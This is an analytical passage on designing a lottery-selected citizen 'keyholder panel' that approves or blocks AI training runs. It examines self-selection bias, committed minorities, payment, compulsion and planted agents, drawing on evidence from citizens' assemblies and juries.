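Members also trusted scientists much more than the public did, and few of them were sceptical about climate change. These gaps are probably larger than a lottery would produce. The recruiters rang 1,500 random telephone numbers, but they also advertised for volunteers and approached about 11,000 people who had already signed up to answer surveys. Paulis and colleagues estimate that about 80% of members came through the advertisement or the survey panel, and 20% through the random calls.

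France recruited almost entirely through random telephone numbers. Recruiters contacted 96,500 numbers and found 4,100 people willing to take part, or 4.2%, which is very close to the rate in the running example. Fabre and colleagues found that the members were broadly similar to the public, though somewhat more favourable to climate policies and more trusting of other people. They were also slightly less keen on redistributing wealth, so they did not lean left on every issue.

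The widest gap between members and the public in France concerned sortition itself. On the first day of the convention, 87% of members were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues, compared with about three in ten of the public. Having just joined such a body may explain some of the members' confidence. The comparison is also weakened because Fabre and colleagues surveyed the public at least six months after the members and had no information on how members voted or where they stood between left and right.

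The smaller differences in France fit the idea that an open call attracts people who already care about the subject, while a closed lottery brings in a smaller share of them. Two assemblies in different countries can't prove this, but a designer has little reason to risk accepting volunteers whom the lottery did not invite.

A pool that leans one way may also reflect the country accurately. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues found that most members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 favoured liberalising abortion law from the start and became more liberal as they deliberated. The public then voted in a referendum largely in line with the assembly's position. Someone who looked only at the members' opinions might have wrongly concluded that activists had filled the assembly.

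Organisers of a keyholder panel could avoid the main weaknesses of these comparisons by asking the whole pool and a random sample of the public the same questions in the same month. With 1,200 people in each group, a gap of more than about four percentage points would be hard to put down to chance. They should ask before anyone has met other volunteers or heard from experts. Volunteers who want a key may still not answer honestly, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

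### Confidence and other traits that usually go unmeasured

Austria provides one of the few measurements of a personality trait among assembly members. In autumn 2023, nine one-day assemblies, one in each province, discussed how the Covid-19 pandemic had been handled and how to prepare for future crises. The national statistics office had invited 14,999 people aged 18 to 89. *Representative Personalities?*, a draft paper by Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, examines the members' locus of control, which is how far people believe that they, rather than luck or other people, control their lives. Members rated how well four statements described them, including "I'm my own boss" and "Fate often gets in the way of my plans".

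On a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score means a stronger sense of control, 316 members averaged 3.95 and 2,603 other people in a comparison survey averaged 3.50. The gap is about 0.6 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical member felt more in control than roughly three-quarters of the public.

Age may explain part of this difference, because the comparison survey targeted people aged 18 to 59, while the assemblies also included older people. Members aged 60 and over scored about 0.26 higher than those under 35. But even if every member had been 60 or over, a difference of that size would explain only a little more than half of the gap.

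The invitation letters also made a difference. Bechtold and colleagues assigned each invited person at random to one of three versions:

- The standard letter asked for people's ideas and proposed solutions.
- The "experience" letter emphasised people's experiences and problems.
- The "voice" letter emphasised personal perspectives and the importance of hearing from people who had not been heard much before.

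The voice letter attracted about 17% more volunteers than the standard one, while the experience letter made almost no difference. Members who received the voice letter scored about 0.13 lower on locus of control than those who received the standard one, or 0.18 lower after allowing for gender and education. By a rough calculation, that closes between a quarter and a third of the gap with the public.

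The headline figure makes the increase in volunteers look more certain than it is. Allowing for chance, the main estimate is compatible with anything from a 1% to a 42% rise in the odds of accepting. A separate analysis in the appendix found a rise of only about 7%, which could easily be chance, and among the nine provinces the rise was largest in Vienna. A designer could reasonably copy the voice letter, since it costs nothing, but shouldn't count on it to fill a pool.

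Education affected acceptance far more than the wording of the letter did. The odds of accepting were about 2.4 times as high for people who had passed the Matura, the Austrian school-leaving examination, as for those who had not. Bechtold and colleagues report that the voice letter put off people without the Matura. But their calculation has no separate term for education, so it mixes the effect of the letter with these people's lower willingness to accept whichever letter they received.

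The Austrian result fits Paulis and colleagues' finding that Luxembourg's members felt more competent to deal with politics than the public did, and Jacquet's observation that some people refuse because they feel unequal to the task. Unusual confidence could help keyholders if they have to resist pressure from companies and governments, but it might also make them too sure of their judgement on technical questions they only half understand.

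Believing that you control your own life is different from wanting control over other people. Neither the Austrian nor the Luxembourg researchers measured a desire for power, and their assemblies would have been a poor place to look for it. Someone who wants power gains little from a one-day discussion of the pandemic but could gain a lot from a key that can delay a billion-dollar project. The lack of evidence of power-seeking in advisory assemblies is therefore little reassurance that people who want power won't volunteer to hold keys.

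### Engaged people and ideologues

People who accept are more politically engaged than people who refuse, but there is little evidence that many are ideologues. An engaged person follows the news and holds opinions but may still change them, whereas an ideologue on a keyholder panel would vote the same way on every training run, whatever the developer's application contained.

There is fairly strong evidence that members are more engaged than the public. Members in Luxembourg were nearly twice as likely as the public to find politics very interesting, and members in France attached more importance to social action and voluntary associations. There is also good evidence that members lean towards the cause under discussion, at least when it is climate change.

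There is much less evidence that volunteers have fixed aims, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Fabre and colleagues asked members of the French convention about the same six climate policies at the first session and again about three months later. The 28 people who responded both times changed 46% of their answers, and 13% of the answers switched between approval and disapproval. Support for denser cities rose from 28% to 60%. Although these were only 28 of about 160 members, and people sometimes answer the same question differently for no particular reason, a group made up of ideologues would not have changed its answers this much.

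In Luxembourg, members' views on climate change hardly shifted over eight months. Their minds may have been closed, or they may already have agreed with most of what the experts told them. In Ireland, a fair proportion of members were undecided about abortion at the start, even though few subjects divide people more deeply. *Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy*, a study of Poland's first national assembly, looks at "dissatisfied and radical participants", so people with radical views do sometimes get in, as some would in a perfectly fair sample of the country.

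None of these studies can rule out a small group with a fixed aim. If such a group made up 1% of a pool, a random sample of 81 people from it would contain none of them 44% of the time. One or two members in the sample would barely affect an average. Ideologues also have less reason to apply to an assembly that only gives advice than to a panel that holds keys. Commitment can lead people to serve despite burdens that deter others, as the case of Adelaide Aglietta in Turin suggests.

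A designer should therefore expect a pool of interested, confident and somewhat like-minded people, and treat the number of ideologues as unknown.

### Which way a keyholder pool might lean on AI

A designer needs to know how many people would reject every training run and how many would approve every one. General poll questions about hope and worry are a poor measure of this, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might still approve a carefully prepared run, and someone who wants faster progress might still reject a reckless one.

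A designer could start by assuming that 1% of adults would reject every run and another 1% would approve every run. These figures are for planning and don't come from a poll. In the example country, each group would have 500,000 people, about 300 of whom would receive one of the 30,000 invitations.

A purpose-built survey could replace the assumptions. Interviewers could show people three applications to train an AI system: one with excellent safety measures, one with ordinary measures and one with glaring faults. Anyone who rejected even the excellent application would count as wanting to halt AI, and anyone who approved even the faulty one as wanting to speed it up regardless of risk. If one of these groups made up 1% of the public, a survey of 5,000 people would find about 50 members, and its estimate of the group's share would usually fall between 0.7% and 1.3%.

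Careless answers could cause a larger error than chance. If 1% of everyone else ticked the wrong boxes, the group would appear to be twice its real size. Interviewers could reduce the problem by asking the questions again in a different form and counting only people whose answers matched.

Climate assemblies suggest that a keyholder pool would lean towards caution. Almost everyone who saw no problem with the climate stayed away from the UK assembly, and people who see no danger in AI may have just as little interest in a panel meant to guard against it. Those who think AI could be catastrophic would have an obvious reason to accept. An invitation that emphasised preventing disaster would probably strengthen this tilt, so it would be safer to describe the work neutrally, by saying that members read applications and decide whether each project may go ahead.

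Other factors could make the volunteers less cautious. A keyholder panel could hold up AI projects directly, which would give enthusiasts, investors and employees of AI companies a strong reason to join. People who opposed climate policy lost little by staying out of climate assemblies, because an assembly could not close a coal mine. The pool of volunteers would also probably contain too many graduates, men and city-dwellers. If those groups are keener on AI than other people, they would offset some of the caution.

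The volunteers seem more likely to lean moderately towards caution than towards speed, but the evidence is an analogy from a different subject and a different kind of body. A lean towards caution would also affect the panel's decisions more, because blocking a training run takes fewer seats than approving one.

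## Calculating how much a committed minority gains

A committed minority is a group of people who share a fixed aim and accept invitations far more often than others, whether or not anyone directs them. Suppose 1% of adults in the example country would reject every training run, and 80% of them would accept an invitation to serve on the keyholder panel, compared with 4% of everyone else. The group would receive about 1% of the invitations but make up about a sixth of the pool.

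### From population share to pool share

Of the 30,000 invitations, about 300 go to members of the group and 29,700 to everyone else. The group supplies 240 volunteers (80% of 300) and everyone else supplies 1,188 (4% of 29,700). The group therefore makes up 240 of the 1,428 people in the pool, a pool share of 16.8%.

The same steps work for any group. Let *f* be the group's share of the population, *g* its acceptance rate and *a* everyone else's acceptance rate. For each invitation sent, organisers can expect *fg* volunteers from the group and (1 − *f*)*a* from everyone else. The pool share *q* is the group's volunteers divided by all volunteers:

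*q* = *fg* / (*fg* + (1 − *f*)*a*)

A rearranged version shows where the advantage comes from:

*q* / (1 − *q*) = *f* / (1 − *f*) × *g* / *a*

The left side is the ratio of group members to other people in the pool, and *f* / (1 − *f*) is the same ratio in the population. Volunteering multiplies the ratio by *g* / *a*. In the example, 80% is 20 times 4%, so a ratio of 1 to 99 in the population becomes 20 to 99 in the pool. A small group's share of the pool grows by slightly less than this factor, here 16.8 times, because the group's own volunteers enlarge the pool.

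Other people's refusals create most of this advantage. If 30% of everyone else accepted, the group would still supply 240 volunteers, but 8,910 other people would join them and the group's share of the pool would fall from 16.8% to 2.6%. Even if every member of the group accepted, its share would rise only to 20.2%, whereas it would reach 28.8% if everyone else's acceptance rate fell from 4% to 2%.

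Organisers could easily overlook such a group, because its volunteers raise the overall acceptance rate only from 4% to about 4.8%. A pilot of 2,000 letters can't reliably detect a difference that small. If organisers measured 4% overall with the group already included, the acceptance rate among everyone else would be about 3.2%, and the group would make up 20% of the pool.

### How small a group could be

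The table gives the pool share of groups of different sizes, all accepting at 80%.

| Group's share of the population | Others accept at 1% | Others accept at 4% | Others accept at 10% | Others accept at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 28.7% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 44.7% | 16.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| 1.6% | 56.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 62.0% | 29.0% | 14.0% | 5.2% |
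| 5% | 80.8% | 51.3% | 29.6% | 12.3% |

If 4% of other people accept, a group needs about 1.6% of the population, or roughly 820,000 people in the example country, to make up a quarter of the pool. The group would need 0.4% of the population if 1% of others accepted, 4% if 10% accepted, and 11% if 30% accepted.

A group's share of the pool depends almost entirely on its size multiplied by its acceptance rate, which gives the share of all adults who both belong to the group and would accept. A group of 1% of adults that accepts at 80% contributes 0.8% of adults, or 400,000 people. A looser movement of 4% that accepts at 20% contributes the same number and would have a pool share of 17.2%. A designer therefore doesn't have to separate a movement's committed members from its casual supporters, provided that they share the aim.

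### Whether a real movement would accept at 80%

Party members have paid to support a cause, so votes within a party give some idea of how many committed people act when asked. When the UK's governing Labour Party elected a deputy leader in October 2025, turnout was 16.6% among 970,642 eligible voters (Labour Party, 2025). Turnout in the previous contest, in 2020, was 58.8% (Croft, 2025, *Lucy Powell wins Labour deputy leadership*).

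The 2025 figure understates the share of party members who voted. LabourList's *Deputy leadership election* (2025) explains that the electorate also included people in affiliated unions and other organisations, who probably voted at a much lower rate. Labour Hub's *Lucy Powell wins Labour deputy leadership election* (2025) cites the polling company Survation's suggestion that around 43% of members may have voted, and estimates the membership at 280,000. If both figures are right, members cast about 120,000 of the 161,000 votes, and turnout among everyone else was about 6%. But the membership estimate may be unreliable, because the same article puts the number of eligible union payers at 1.2 million, which is more than the whole electorate.

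A keyholder would serve for months, much longer than the few minutes it takes to vote in a party election, which suggests a rate below 43%. But one key among 12 could decide whether a training run goes ahead, whereas a single vote among 161,000 hardly matters, so a movement that cared about AI might respond much more strongly than Labour members did to their ballot.

Flanigan and colleagues estimated people's chances of accepting an invitation to Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly. When they added concern about climate change to the traits in their model, about 1% of the public had an estimated chance above 15%. This 1% made up 6.8% of the pool. Since 2.9% of everyone invited accepted, the formula implies that these people accepted at about 20%. No campaign urged them to apply, and the assembly only gave advice, so a movement seeking keys could have a higher acceptance rate. They had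 similar recorded traits but no agreed aim, so the 6.8% was not a voting bloc.

### How much more often activists respond

Surveys measure the gap between activists and other people more directly. *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* (Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, 2017) compares American telephone polls, which about 9% of people answered, with a government survey that had a response rate of 87%. The table adds the response rates implied by the differences between their results.

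| Activity | Share of all adults | Share of poll respondents | Implied response rate of people who did this | Implied response rate of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted a public official | 10% | 25% | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| Took part in a civic or service association | 6% | 15% | 22.5% | 8.1% |
| Worked with neighbours on a local problem | 8% | 46% | 52% | 5.3% |

People who contacted officials or belonged to civic associations were about three times as likely to respond as others, and people who worked with neighbours were almost ten times as likely. The last figure is so large that it may partly reflect differences between the two surveys. Respondents can also exaggerate their good deeds, though Keeter and colleagues think refusals are probably the main cause of the gaps.

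Voting records avoid the problem of exaggeration. When Keeter and colleagues matched mobile numbers to a voter database, they found that 49% of respondents had voted in 2014, compared with 33% of non-respondents. Voters were therefore nearly twice as likely as non-voters to take part. Organisers of Pnyx25, a Swiss citizens' assembly, found a similar imbalance among people who registered, with too many frequent voters and too few people who seldom vote.

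These activists were interested in public life in general, whereas a committed minority would be interested in one subject. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, by Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), tested the effect of subject by inviting people from five populations with known interests to answer surveys on five topics. People responded more often when the topic interested them, according to *The presentation of a web survey, nonresponse and measurement error*, a later study of a web panel that cites the result. People who already care about AI would likewise be more likely to accept an invitation to decide on AI projects.

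None of this evidence supports a rate as high as 80% for a whole movement. The next table uses lower rates for the movement and keeps everyone else at 4%.

| Group's acceptance rate | Basis | Pool share of a group of 1% | Population share needed for a quarter of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Assumption in the example | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| 43% | Survation's suggestion for Labour members | 9.8% | 3.0% |
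| 20% | Most willing 1% in Climate Assembly UK | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| 12% | Three times everyone else's rate, as for people who contact officials | 2.9% | 10.0% |

An acceptance rate between 20% and 45% seems more plausible than 80% for a movement of half a million people. This is a judgement, because no one has measured how activists respond to an offer of real power. The 80% figure is still useful as a stress test, because a campaign could tell its supporters to watch for the letter and accept it, and nearly all of a small hard core might do so.

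### Whether its members would vote together

A movement's share of the pool overstates its strength if its members disagree about particular training runs. Labour's members and affiliates split 54% to 46% between two Labour candidates, and the winner was not the leadership's choice. A movement against dangerous AI could split similarly between people who want no more large training runs and people who would accept one with strong safeguards.

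The calculation should therefore count only people who would give the same answer whatever the application contained. If a quarter of the group's 240 volunteers were persuadable, the remaining 180 would make up 12.6% of the pool. Deliberation could reduce the number further, since many members of the French climate convention changed their answers within three months.

However, people who would give every application the same answer would not need to conspire. A keyholder either signs or doesn't, so four members who each refuse every application would block every training run without ever speaking to one another. Members of a group with a more complicated aim, such as approving one company's projects and rejecting its rivals', would need to know which applications to favour and would probably need instructions.

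### When opposed movements both turn out

If a second group, another 1% of adults, would approve every run and also accept at a rate of 80%, each group supplies 240 volunteers and everyone else supplies 1,176, so each group makes up 14.5% of the pool. Adding the second group reduces the first group's share by only 2.3 percentage points, but it reduces the share of people with open minds from 83% to 71%.

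Two equal and opposed groups would cancel each other out in a simple majority vote, but on the keyholder panel four refusals outweigh eight approvals. Equal turnout would therefore still favour the side that wanted to block.

The two sides might not turn out equally anyway. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed 10 million mock ballots before the presidential election and wrongly predicted that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt. *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* estimates that nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, compared with about a fifth of Roosevelt's. Landon's supporters were angry about Roosevelt's policies and could show it by replying. The estimate relies on a later survey in which 64% of recipients claimed to have replied, although only 24% had, so the analysis had to correct for false claims.

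Michigan had a wider gap when it recruited citizens to redraw its electoral districts. Presidential elections there are usually close, but 35% of the first 3,033 applications that officials processed came from Democrats and 14% from Republicans, according to Bridge Michigan's *Thousands want to draw Michigan's political districts*. Some applicants had been sent a letter at random and others had found the form online, so the figures do not show how each party's supporters responded to the letters alone. The imbalance could not carry over to the next stage because the state constitution reserved 60 of the 200 semi-final places for each party and 80 for people who supported neither, as the State of Michigan's *Arriving soon applications to serve on the independent citizens redistricting commission* (2019) explains.

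Opposed camps sometimes respond at the same rate. In Keeter and colleagues' voter database, 54% of both respondents and nonrespondents leaned Democratic, and 35% of both leaned Republican. But neither side stands to win anything by answering a telephone poll. The *Digest* poll and the Michigan commission gave people a chance to influence politics, or at least to feel that they had, and a keyholder panel would offer more influence than either. If only 20% of the group that approves every run accepted, that group would make up 4.1% of the pool, and the group that rejects every run would make up 16.3%.

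### Why sending more invitations does not help

Sending more invitations does not change the group's expected share of the volunteer pool. If organisers send *N* letters, they can expect *Nfg* volunteers from the group and *N*(1 − *f*)*a* from everyone else, so *N* cancels out of the share. With 300,000 letters instead of 30,000, the group would supply 2,400 of 14,280 volunteers, which is still 16.8%.

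A larger mailing makes that share more predictable but does not move it towards the group's 1% share of the population. With 3,000 letters, the group would usually make up between 11% and 23% of the pool. With 30,000 it would usually make up between 15% and 19%, and with 300,000 its share would be very close to 16.8%. Spada and Peixoto make the same point about assemblies, that a larger sample does not remove a bias caused by refusals.

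The *Digest* received more than 2 million replies and still underestimated Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote by 19.6 percentage points. Unequal response accounts for 13.7 of those points, and the magazine's choice of whom to write to accounts for the rest. Modern polls have the same problem. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 election, matched to the population on traits such as gender and race. In California, 4,035 responses estimated Donald Trump's share of the vote about as accurately as a random sample of 13 people would have. Wyoming's 88 responses were about as accurate as a random sample of 17. Some of the error came from including people who did not vote, but most of it remained among confirmed voters.

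Sending more letters can help organisers find enough people from a group that rarely volunteers. Ten times as many letters would have given Climate Assembly UK around 40 volunteers who were "not at all concerned" about climate change, instead of four. Organisers can use those extra volunteers only if they ask about the trait and reserve seats for people who have it.

Random invitations do limit a committed minority in another way, because its members cannot apply unless they receive a letter. Spada and Peixoto describe a case without that limit. In 2009, the White House let anyone submit questions to President Obama and vote on them online. After a campaign by NORML, a group that wants to legalise marijuana, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget were about legalisation.

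## Persuading, paying or compelling more people to serve

Organisers can reduce a committed minority's share of the pool by persuading more other people to accept. In the running example, the group's share would fall from 16.8% to 9.2% if 8% of other people accepted instead of 4%.

A larger pool doesn't help if the new volunteers include the same share of enthusiasts. Suppose a generous salary doubles acceptance from 20% to 40% inside the group and from 4% to 8% outside it. The pool would be about twice as large, but the group would still make up 4.8% of it. Organisers need measures that persuade people who would otherwise refuse and have little effect on people who would come anyway.

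### Payment and job protection

Most of the evidence on pay comes from American courts. None of the three bodies in Jacquet's study of refusals paid its members, as a commenter on Equality by Lot's post about Jacquet points out.

El Paso County in Texas began paying jurors $40 a day in 1999, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A new motion to make jury service more attractive*. The old rate was $6. Turnout rose from 22% to 46%, according to a blog post, *Jury Summons* (2014), but participation in Dallas County fell when Texas extended the higher rate to other counties. *Increasing the Incentive to Serve*, a study of four large Texas counties, found that, on average, a larger percentage of jurors was available in the years after the pay increase. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of pay from the effects of other changes at the same time.

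California planned a better test, in which seven courts were to pay jurors more and cover more of their expenses. The state set aside $27 million for it, according to Superior Court of Alameda County's *Jury Duty Pilot Program Suspended*. The legislature then took back the unspent money to help close a budget deficit. Hamilton, Novitt and colleagues (2026) had only limited data to evaluate in *Juror Compensation Effects on Diversity and Participation*.

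San Francisco raised the daily rate from $15 to $100 for jurors on low and moderate incomes. Local News Matters' *Providing $100 per day to jurors increased economic, racial diversity of juries* (2023) reports that 84% of participants said they could not have served without the money. A high figure was to be expected, because the scheme was for people whom the San Francisco Treasurer's Office's *Be The Jury One-Year Evaluation* describes as unable to serve without financial hardship. Still, participants' median household income was $38,000, so the money did reach people who are often missing from juries.

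Better evidence on who responds to money comes from a Covid-19 antibody study in which researchers varied the payment at random. At low payments, take-up differed widely by race and income. High payments raised participation in every group, especially those that had been under-represented, and the sample came to resemble the population on race, income and several measures of health. Giving a blood sample is much less of a commitment than holding a key, but a keyholder pool would probably have similar gaps in participation.

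Small payments do little to raise participation. *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments?* reports offers to 1,734 people, in which raising the advertised payment from $5 to $15 had no detectable effect and offers of up to $100 had a marginal one. Gifts may even put people off. In 2020, researchers asked residents of three Swiss communes to choose between imaginary local assemblies whose features varied at random. Residents were less willing to attend when the commune offered a gift, possibly because they saw attendance as a civic duty and disliked mixing it with reward. These choices were hypothetical, so people might respond differently to a real gift.

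A keyholder panel could afford proper salaries. Paying twelve members $60,000 a year each would cost $720,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of the projects they would rule on. But someone invited to join the pool would have only a 1 in 100 chance of a seat, so the salary would be worth $600 to them on average. It would mainly help by assuring people that they could afford to serve if the lottery picked them, which removes one reason to refuse.

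A salary is little use to someone who would lose a career by serving, so the law would also have to guarantee leave and a job to return to. *Why Won't They Come?* (Hannaford-Agor, Moffett and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 10% of people who had missed jury service in Harris County, Texas, said their employer would not pay them, and 3% said their employer would not give them time off. These figures come from only about 100 people, whose service might have lasted a day. Many more employers would object to a year's absence.

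### Addresses, reminders and visits

Some people are counted as refusing because the letter never reached them. In Harris County, 36% of those who explained their absence said they had received no summons, and the post office returned 15% of the court's summonses in 2022. If 15% of invitations to a keyholder panel were also undeliverable, correcting every address would raise the acceptance rate from 4% to about 4.7%. The gain would probably be largest among people who move often, such as young adults and tenants.

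Reminders are also cheap. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Underuse Court Date Reminders* (2025) cites a review in which reminders improved court attendance in 11 of 12 studies and cut failures to appear by 11% to 61%. Reminders would do less for people with no duty to respond, since those summoned to court were legally obliged to appear and many had presumably forgotten. But the extra people they bring in should at least be the right ones, because anyone hoping for a key would respond without a reminder.

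The wording of the letter matters less, to judge by the modest and uncertain gain from Austria's "voice" letter.

In-person visits cost the most. Involve, a British organisation that advises on citizens' assemblies, says that personal contact lets recruiters address worries on the spot and may reduce later dropouts, but it gives no acceptance rates. Speaking to people does not guarantee that many will accept. The French climate convention recruited by telephone and found only 4.2% willing. Involve also warns that the method relies on the integrity of recruiters, who may turn to people they already know. This is a serious weakness for a panel with real power, because one recruiter could steer friends towards a seat. Organisers could limit the risk by sending visitors only to addresses already chosen by the lottery and checking a sample of the visits.

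### Shorter and safer service

Some of the highest acceptance rates, including the 44% in Georgia, are probably high partly because the events were short and local. The country's first citizens' assemblies met in the towns of Rustavi and Ozurgeti in spring 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Rustavi and Ozurgeti Municipalities started first Citizens' Assemblies in Georgia* (2023). One discussed a floodplain forest and the other parking. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Citizens' Assembly in Georgia* lists 36 and 28 members, and each assembly met on three days.

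If the 44% comes from one of these assemblies, it is weak evidence of people's willingness to hold a key for a year. Parking is a familiar subject, three days is a short commitment, and organisers who need 28 people can approach each of them personally. Neither account explains how the organisers contacted people, so personal recruitment remains a guess.

The Swiss residents also preferred shorter meetings. A designer could apply this by drawing a new panel for each training run, as courts do for each trial, so that members serve for a few weeks instead of a year. But each panel would start without experience, so it would have to learn how to read an application and would depend more on whoever taught it.

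Keeping names secret would make service safer. Involve compares assembly members with jurors, whose identities courts protect so that nobody can lobby or pressure them, and *L'Espresso* left out the Turin jurors' names for a similar reason. Nobody knows how many more people would agree to serve as a result. Secrecy should help most with people who fear attention, and it would make the post less attractive to anyone who wanted fame. But voters could not judge for themselves whether a keyholder had a conflict of interest. The organisers could publish members' ages, regions and occupations in broad groups, along with the panel's reasons for each decision.

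### A compulsory meeting with a voluntary post

A reader of the writer Hugh Pope's newsletter has proposed a compromise between invitation and conscription. Everyone picked by lottery would have to attend a selection meeting to hear about the task and how the assembly worked, but could then decline to serve.

Summoning people to a meeting would reach those who throw the letter away, and it might change the minds of those who doubt they could do the job. Suppose half of those summoned came and a fifth of them agreed to serve. The acceptance rate would be 10%, and the committed minority's share of the pool would fall to 7.5%. To fill a pool of 1,200, organisers would have to summon 12,000 people and hold 60 meetings of 100. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the effect.

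Results from Harris County suggest that people may respond better to a demand than to a request. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues wrote to 5,000 people who had missed jury service. Half were told to explain why they had not come, and 158 of them answered online. The other half were asked to help the court learn why some people don't respond, and only 56 answered. The researchers had expected the gentler letter to get more replies. Still, about 94% of the people who received the demand ignored it.

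### Compulsory service

Compulsory service would eliminate self-selection if everyone obeyed. The table shows what happens to the committed minority when only some other people obey, assuming every member of the minority turns up.

| Arrangement | Other people who enter the pool | Group members who enter | Group's pool share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, as in the example | 4% | 80% | 16.8% |
| Compulsory meeting, voluntary post | 10% | 80% | 7.5% |
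| Compulsory service, with attendance as in Japan | 22% | 100% | 4.4% |
| Compulsory service, half of others comply | 50% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Compulsory service, everyone complies | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

Even badly enforced compulsion would therefore do more against a committed minority than any plausible salary. People usually argue for compulsion on the grounds of civic duty, and someone who thinks service is good for citizens can favour it even where volunteers are typical of the population. Mark Rice-Oxley (2020), an editor at The Guardian, suggested that "a stint or two" on a citizens' assembly should perhaps be mandatory, like jury service, after watching one that already seemed to reflect its community well. The designer of a keyholder panel wants compulsion for a different reason, which is that the panel's volunteers would not be typical.

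The first argument against compelling people to serve is that they may do the job badly. A keyholder must read long technical applications and look after a key for months. An unwilling member may do neither, and four members who neglected the job would block every training run. Others might sign whatever the staff recommended or follow the most confident member, which would give a committed colleague influence beyond a single key. Volunteers have shown some willingness to do the reading. These objections rest on common sense, not measured effects, and a volunteer's diligence is of little help if they made up their mind before applying.

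The danger to keyholders is a stronger objection to compulsion. A state that forces people to hold keys becomes responsible for what happens to them, perhaps for years after they hand the keys back. Compulsion may not work anyway, since many of the citizens called in Turin avoided their legal duty by reporting sick.

A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of choosing representatives by lot suggested making service compulsory for terms of days or weeks, perhaps with a fine set as a share of income for those who stay away, and voluntary for terms of years. On that view, serving on a panel drawn for a single application could be compulsory, but holding a key for a year should probably be voluntary.

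### The bias that remains in compulsory juries

American juries show how far compulsion falls short in practice. Spada and Peixoto note that they often contain too many white, older and educated people. The sorting happens in several places:

- **Lists.** Harris County draws names from registered voters and people with a Texas driving licence or identity card, so anyone on neither list is never called. New York combines five lists, including taxpayers and people on benefits, but New York State Unified Court System's *15th annual report Pursuant to Section 528 of the Judiciary Law* (2025) explains that qualified residents may also volunteer for the pool. A keyholder lottery should not copy that, because a committed minority would no longer have to wait for a letter.
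- **Excusals.** Texas exempts people over 70, students and those who are the main carer for someone else.
- **Non-response.** More than 2.7 million of the 10.6 million Californians summoned in one year failed to appear, and about 21% of the state's courts impose no penalty, according to CBS News.

Stricter enforcement has not solved non-response to jury summonses. In Philadelphia, 35% of people summoned in one year did not respond, although they risked a fine of up to $500 or ten days in prison. Several other cities have called absentees to special hearings, but a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) found that any improvement was usually short-lived. Threats also cannot influence people who never received the summons. Zemser's *Targeting Noncompliant Jurors* found that this was the most common reason for not responding in another enforcement programme.

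*Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2021) compared each postal district's share of the roughly 300,000 people who reported for jury service in Harris County between 2005 and 2012 with its share of the adult population. A quarter of districts had less than 61% of their proportional share, and another quarter had more than 139%. The under-represented districts were poorer and had more Black and Hispanic residents. Nearly all of the imbalance existed before lawyers began to reject individual jurors. Some of it may reflect adults who cannot serve because they are not citizens.

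The imbalance affected verdicts. Courts assigned people to trials more or less at random, so Anwar and colleagues could compare similar cases that drew different pools. They estimate that juries with a proportional mix of districts would have halved the median sentence of Black defendants and cut their chance of a life sentence by two-thirds.

Compulsion therefore leaves enough bias to change decisions, so a keyholder panel would still need quotas. But this bias is far smaller than the bias towards a committed minority among volunteers. The best-represented quarter of districts supplied jurors at a little over twice the rate, or somewhat more, of the worst-represented quarter, while the minority in the example accepts 20 times as often as everyone else.

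### Choosing measures for keyholders

People drawn for a year-long post with some danger should have a salary, a guaranteed job to return to, secrecy about their names and the freedom to refuse. Organizers should also use accurate addresses and send reminders, since both cost very little.

A salary would attract some people who mainly want the money. They are a smaller threat than people who want the power, because they have no shared view of AI and would dilute any group that did. A flat salary near the national median would appeal most to people on low incomes, who are scarce in most pools. The salary should not depend on what the panel decides. A fee for each application, for instance, would give members a reason to please developers in order to receive more applications. Spada and Peixoto caution that nobody knows what new biases large incentives might bring.

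Organisers can do less about people who want power. The Swiss residents were keener to attend when the agenda was important, so the authority that makes the job seem worthwhile to a sceptic will also attract someone who wants to control others. Advertising should emphasise the work and the support available rather than how much a single key can stop.

There is little evidence on these measures, so organisers should test them before relying on them. They could send 4,000 real invitations and offer a higher salary in half of them, chosen at random. A rise in acceptance from 4% to 6% would usually show up clearly. They should also compare the two groups of volunteers on income, education and opinions about AI, to see whether the higher salary brought in more people of the same kind. If paid, private and well-advertised service still attracted very few people, the next step would be to try a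 compulsory meeting, because it takes up one day and forces nobody to hold a key.

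## Keeping planted agents out of the pool

A planted agent seeks a seat on behalf of a hidden sponsor, such as an AI company, a foreign intelligence service or a rich campaigner. Members of a committed minority volunteer because they share an aim, whereas a sponsor chooses its agents and tells them how to vote. The sponsor therefore needs only a few reliable people on the panel, not a large following, but getting them through the lottery is difficult.

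### How many agents a sponsor would need

In the running example, an agent has a 1 in 1,667 chance of getting a letter. An agent who accepts then has a 1 in 100 chance of winning one of the 12 seats. The chance of passing both lotteries is about 1 in 167,000, so a sponsor would need about that many agents in the population to expect one seat.

The same calculation works for any panel. Let *P* be the population, *N* the number of letters, *a* the acceptance rate among everyone invited (agents included) and *s* the number of seats. An agent's chance of a letter is *N* / *P*, and the pool contains *Na* people, so:

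chance of a seat = *N* / *P* × *s* / (*Na*) = *s* / (*aP*)

agents needed for one expected seat = *aP* / *s*

The number of letters sent doesn't affect planted agents' share of the pool, just as it doesn't affect a committed minority's. A sponsor who wants one seat in 12 has to supply a twelfth of the 2 million adults who would accept an invitation.

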